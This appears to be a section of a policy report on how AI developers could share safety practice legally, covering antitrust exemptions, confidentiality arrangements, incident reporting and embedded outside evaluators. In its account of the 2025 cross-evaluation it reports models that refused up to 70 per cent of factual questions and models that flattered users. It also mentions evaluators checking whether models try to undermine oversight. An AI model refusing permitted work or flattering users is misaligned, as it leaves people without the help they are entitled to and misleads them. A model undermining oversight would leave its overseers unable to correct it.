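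An American exemption wouldn't protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

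In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although the technology was available. Daimler had reported the cartel and paid no fine. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as jointly developing software to control the dose of cleaning fluid. By analogy, two AI developers could probably build a better containment test together, but couldn't agree that neither would exceed the standard set by the EU AI Act.

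### The dispute over an exemption

Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what developers may do together. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a narrow waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety measures, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. An article in Lawfare argues that even the perception of legal risk can deter cautious companies, and suggests that Congress create safe harbours or copy the cybersecurity exemption. In a Just Security article, people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the Banks–Schiff bill, urge Congress to pass it.

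Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, has said his company's current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't need a waiver. His position is compatible with Amodei's, since companies can discuss standards under current law but still need protection to slow down together.

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration is hostile to the request and calls it "moat-digging", meaning that it would make it harder for newcomers to compete. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". PYMNTS reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

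Antitrust specialists appear to be less divided. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked a group of them whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many of those thought guidance or a business review letter would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers without names, so the arguments are useful but are weak evidence of what the profession thinks.

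Much of this dispute concerns agreements to slow down. The companies may need a new law to permit such an agreement, because a court could consider it illegal in itself and might not accept the safety benefit as a defence. These agreements also raise the strongest suspicion that developers are using safety to protect themselves from competition. If three leading developers all postpone their next models, each can continue selling its current one without fear of being overtaken, and they may press for rules that hold back everyone else.

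Mentoring raises this suspicion much less, because it makes another company a stronger competitor. It would deserve suspicion if the stronger partners chose only companies they hoped to buy, or agreed not to help newcomers. Newcomers are already at a disadvantage because no startup belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and a small company can't easily pay for months of legal advice.

The argument that lawyers prevent engineers from talking applies directly to mentoring, but guidance or a letter from an antitrust agency could address much of it. The argument that official reviews are too slow applies mainly to emergencies. Partners can prepare for emergencies by naming in their mentoring contract whom they will warn, and about what, if they find a dangerous flaw that affects other developers.

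Congress could pass the exemption for assistance without the one for delays, since the Banks–Schiff bill puts them in separate paragraphs. This would protect mentors and avoid the most controversial part of the proposal, but it would not make mentoring attractive on its own. In the invented example, removing the antitrust risk saves the mentor $1.5 million, but a mentor that expected to lose $25 million in profit would still need a fee of $24 million.

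## Sharing safety practice without disclosing secrets

Even when two developers can legally talk, each has things it can't safely tell the other. The helper's lessons may involve trade secrets or details of dangerous tests, and the weaker partner must admit its failings to a competitor before it can get useful advice. The partners can keep much of this private, because the other side rarely needs the secret itself.

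### What the stronger partner can pass on

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and a company that shares it carelessly can lose legal protection for it. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Under American rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California can count as an export, so the partners may have to check the nationality of everyone present.

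| What the helper could share | Main obstacle | Version it can usually share |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies | Security details, such as who can approve access | The policy without those details |
| Evaluation methods | Trade secrets, and dangerous information in some biological and cyber tests | Procedures and code, demonstrated on a harmless task |
| Test questions | Dangerous information, and loss of value if a developer trains on them | Retired questions, or a score from a test that someone else runs |
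| Safeguard designs | Security, because attackers could study them, and trade secrets | The general design and its measured performance |
| Incident details | Customer data, unfixed weaknesses and legal exposure | The cause, warning signs and remedy, after the fix |
| Model internals | Trade secrets, security and sometimes export control | A demonstration on a model that anyone can download |

Sharing test questions can ruin the test, so a helper with 200 questions could give its partner a random half and keep the rest hidden. If the partner's model then handles 90 of the disclosed questions safely but only 70 of the hidden ones, its developer has probably trained it on the disclosed questions without fixing the underlying weakness. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries.

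Model internals, which include the weights, architecture and training code, are among a developer's most valuable secrets, but a mentor seldom needs to show them. An engineer can use a freely available model to teach a partner how to monitor a model's reasoning, although some lessons won't carry over to a more capable model. Export rules can also change quickly. According to Just Security, the US government's controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models lasted 18 days. Controls of that length could interrupt a six-month partnership.

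Developers can give some kinds of help while disclosing almost nothing. Felstead suggests that they could support smaller labs by sharing computing power for safety work. A weaker partner that already knows how to run a test but lacks the computing power to run it often would benefit without learning any of the helper's methods.

### What the weaker partner has to reveal

Diagnosing a weaker developer's safety problems starts with test results that it would prefer to hide, because they could drive customers away or help attackers. The stronger developer can usually work from a list of failure types and how often each occurs, and see individual examples only for the weakness it is fixing.

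Logs of real use are harder to share because they contain customer data. The weaker partner can remove names and account details, but a conversation may still identify its author. It is safer for the stronger partner to write a search of the logs and the weaker partner's staff to run it, returning only counts and invented examples. This works for known problems but may miss unexpected ones that an experienced engineer might notice by reading the logs.

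The helper also needs to know who can delay a release and whether they have ever done so. Embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit discourage companies from sharing this, since a written record that managers ignored a warning would help anyone suing the company. Interviews can supply the facts without anyone copying internal documents, although a court might still order the interviewer to disclose notes.

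An unreleased model reveals the most about the weaker partner's plans, and its test results are also sensitive under antitrust law. An outside tester can examine the model and tell the stronger partner only which weaknesses need work. A full description of the weaker partner's defences would be dangerous if it leaked, so the weaker partner can describe its security in general terms and have a specialist firm check the details.

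A diagnosis may also uncover an incident that the law requires the weaker partner to report. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger reporting duties. The Forum's members would benefit from lighter duties, but the incentive to share less is real. A funder shouldn't promise to keep such an incident from the authorities. It could agree in advance who will report it and, where the law allows, give the weaker partner time to establish the cause first.

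### Passing information through an intermediary

Partners can share safety practice through an intermediary they both trust. A developer sends the intermediary a report about a weakness and its remedy, and the staff there remove customer data, trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. They then describe the weakness and the remedy to named engineers at other companies, without showing them the original evidence, and record what those engineers may do with the information. This can fail if somebody hacks the intermediary, or if the engineers can guess which developer sent the report from the details that remain.

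In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement. It lets them share three types of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The first is weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The second is threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon.

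The agreement also lets recipients use the information only for safety purposes, such as improving safeguards, evaluations, monitoring or incident plans. A recipient could break this rule without meaning to, because an engineer who learns how a rival's model fails can't forget it when she next works on a product.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The update credits the exchange with helping firms improve their models' safety, but doesn't give the number of reports or an example of a weakness that a member fixed. Because the Forum is the companies' own association, its account is good evidence that members shared information but weak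 evidence that their models became safer.

Members later used the Forum for a more commercial purpose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through it to detect distillation, although caution about antitrust law may have limited how much they shared. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), asks for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share.

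The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement therefore covers the four highest-graded developers in the Future of Life Institute's index but none of the five lowest-graded. In February 2026, the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. Even if the trial goes ahead, its focus on national security may rule out Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

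### Walled-off teams and visiting staff

Companies planning a merger often let a small "clean team" see confidential information that their sales and product staff can't. Mentoring partners could do the same. Each would name a few engineers, who would sign a confidentiality agreement, keep the other company's material on separate computers and share only agreed conclusions with their colleagues. These engineers would also not work on competing products for some months afterwards.

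If engineers at the two companies share their work directly, but not with colleagues who set prices and plan releases, they can exchange far more detail than an intermediary could pass on, including drafts, failed attempts and the reasons behind a design. But this arrangement relies on the engineers' discretion, and a breach is hard to prove because two companies can easily have the same idea independently.

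Suppose a leak of the helper's methods would cost it $100 million, and open contact between the companies has a 3 per cent chance of causing one. The expected loss is $3 million, which raises the helper's minimum fee in the earlier invented example from $4 million to $7 million. Using walled-off teams might reduce the chance to 1 per cent, which would cut the expected loss by $2 million, so the teams are worthwhile if they cost less than that. They may well cost more, because a developer with ten suitable engineers would have trouble keeping three of them away from its own products for half a year.

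Secondment, in which an employee works at the other company for a time, is the best way to pass on know-how that nobody has written down. If the helper's engineers go to the weaker partner, they can leave their own company's files behind, so most of the secrets at risk are the weaker partner's. If the weaker partner's engineers go to the helper, they can watch a good testing team at work but may also see the helper's unreleased models. A helper worried about leaks would prefer to send its own people, while a weaker partner that fears a takeover might prefer to send its own instead.

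Secondees can leak information in both directions because they eventually go home. The host can limit this by giving them access only to the systems they are helping to fix. If that access is too narrow, secondees will miss problems elsewhere, which defeats part of the purpose of inviting an experienced outsider.

### Anonymous incident reports

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood its landing instructions and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

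The American aviation authorities responded with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe mistakes and near misses to NASA, which isn't their regulator. NASA staff can call the reporter to clarify what happened. They remove names and other identifying details, return the slip that identifies the reporter, and add the account to a public database. If a hazard is urgent, they send an alert.

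The system also gives people a reason to report. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. An AI regulator could offer something similar to developers that report near misses. The Frontier Model Forum considers voluntary channels better than mandatory ones for near misses and other early warnings.

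Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of American pilots could have made a given mistake, but only a few developers run tests with hundreds of agents at once, and their rivals could probably guess which one had reported a failure. The body receiving the reports could wait until it had several similar cases and then publish their common causes. That would protect the sources, but another developer might have the same accident during the delay.

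A report also describes what went wrong without showing a weaker developer's staff how to fix it. United's warning would have been enough for a TWA crew, who already knew how to fly higher, but a developer that learns its sandbox has a common flaw may still need an engineer to help rebuild it.

### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic avoided many of these disclosures by testing each other's models through an API, without exchanging model weights. They switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

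The companies published the results that August, and they were mixed enough to be useful to both. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following the right instructions when a user's request conflicted with the developer's. But the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, and on some factual tests they refused up to 70 per cent of questions. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Nearly all the models sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

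The comparison between companies was rough, since each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them. It also covered only released models, so it couldn't have prevented a dangerous release. The two companies, both leading developers, only identified problems, and no engineers stayed on to help fix them.

Testing through a software connection can still leak information, because the company hosting the model can record the test questions, and the tester can keep the answers and use them to train a competing model. The agreement the two companies were reportedly negotiating in 2026 would forbid either from keeping the other's data. A weaker developer could accept such a test quite easily, because it reveals little more than a determined customer could discover.

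### Evaluators who work inside several developers

An outside evaluator can see much more if its staff work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" at his company too. The two companies have since carried out these pledges to different extents.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, had begun to receive employee-like access. The company reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions.

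Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators start with less access, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

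OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four organisations and different terms for each.

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to undermine oversight | Staff interviews are publishable only if OpenAI confirms the content or Apollo verifies it independently |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
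| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Examines the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. In return, Transluce may publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the pilot's limits publicly. These rights are valuable because readers can at least learn whether an evaluator that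 found no problems was restricted in its search.

Critics consider the programme weaker than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge.

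Short visits also leave less time for people to do the analysis themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than people. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves acknowledged this limitation. A helper with only two weeks to diagnose a weaker partner's problems would have the same difficulty.

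METR now has agreements with both companies, so its staff could notice that one has solved a problem the other still has. Developers let them in because they promise confidentiality, which means they can't share one company's methods with the other, although they will inevitably use the general experience they gain. A pairing scheme could add a reuse clause, in which the stronger developer lists the methods an evaluator may teach elsewhere. The funder would pay the developer for that permission and the evaluator for the teaching, so the two competitors would never need to meet.

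Most evaluators are hired to find and report problems, so they would have to change their role to become mentors. Goodfire's work is closer to mentoring because its findings go to the researchers who can fix the model. Someone who helps repair a safeguard shouldn't later judge whether it works, so it would make sense to have different people teach and test, with a waiting period before anyone switches roles. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

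These arrangements send outside experts to the two developers with the highest grades in the index, which need them least. Evaluators have limited staff and good reason to work with the developers of the most capable models. The developers with the lowest grades have made no comparable promises, so a funder would have to pay for evaluators' time there and give those developers a reason to let them in.

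### What the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets American companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Indicators are technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server, and defensive measures are techniques for detecting or stopping one. A company that follows the Act's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information, is protected from lawsuits over the sharing. The Act's antitrust exemption covers both sharing this information and helping another company deal with a threat. A company that gives information to the government keeps its trade secret protection for that information.

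The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and in November 2025 Congress revived it only until the end of January 2026. It covers information that partners share in December 2026 only if Congress has extended it again, so their lawyers would need to confirm its status first. Information that companies shared while the Act was in force keeps its protection.

Even in force, the Act would cover only part of a mentoring agreement. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an unauthorised attempt to harm an information system or the data on it, so it does not cover methods for biological testing, which involve no such attempt. Jailbreaks and distillation may or may not be covered, because the definition excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. Just Security presents the Banks–Schiff bill as a way to fill this gap.

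Mondaq compares sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques to the technical exchanges that the antitrust agencies approved in 2014. A helper could therefore send warnings about attackers through one channel and lessons on testing through another, so that a gap in the Act's protection for the lessons wouldn't delay urgent warnings.
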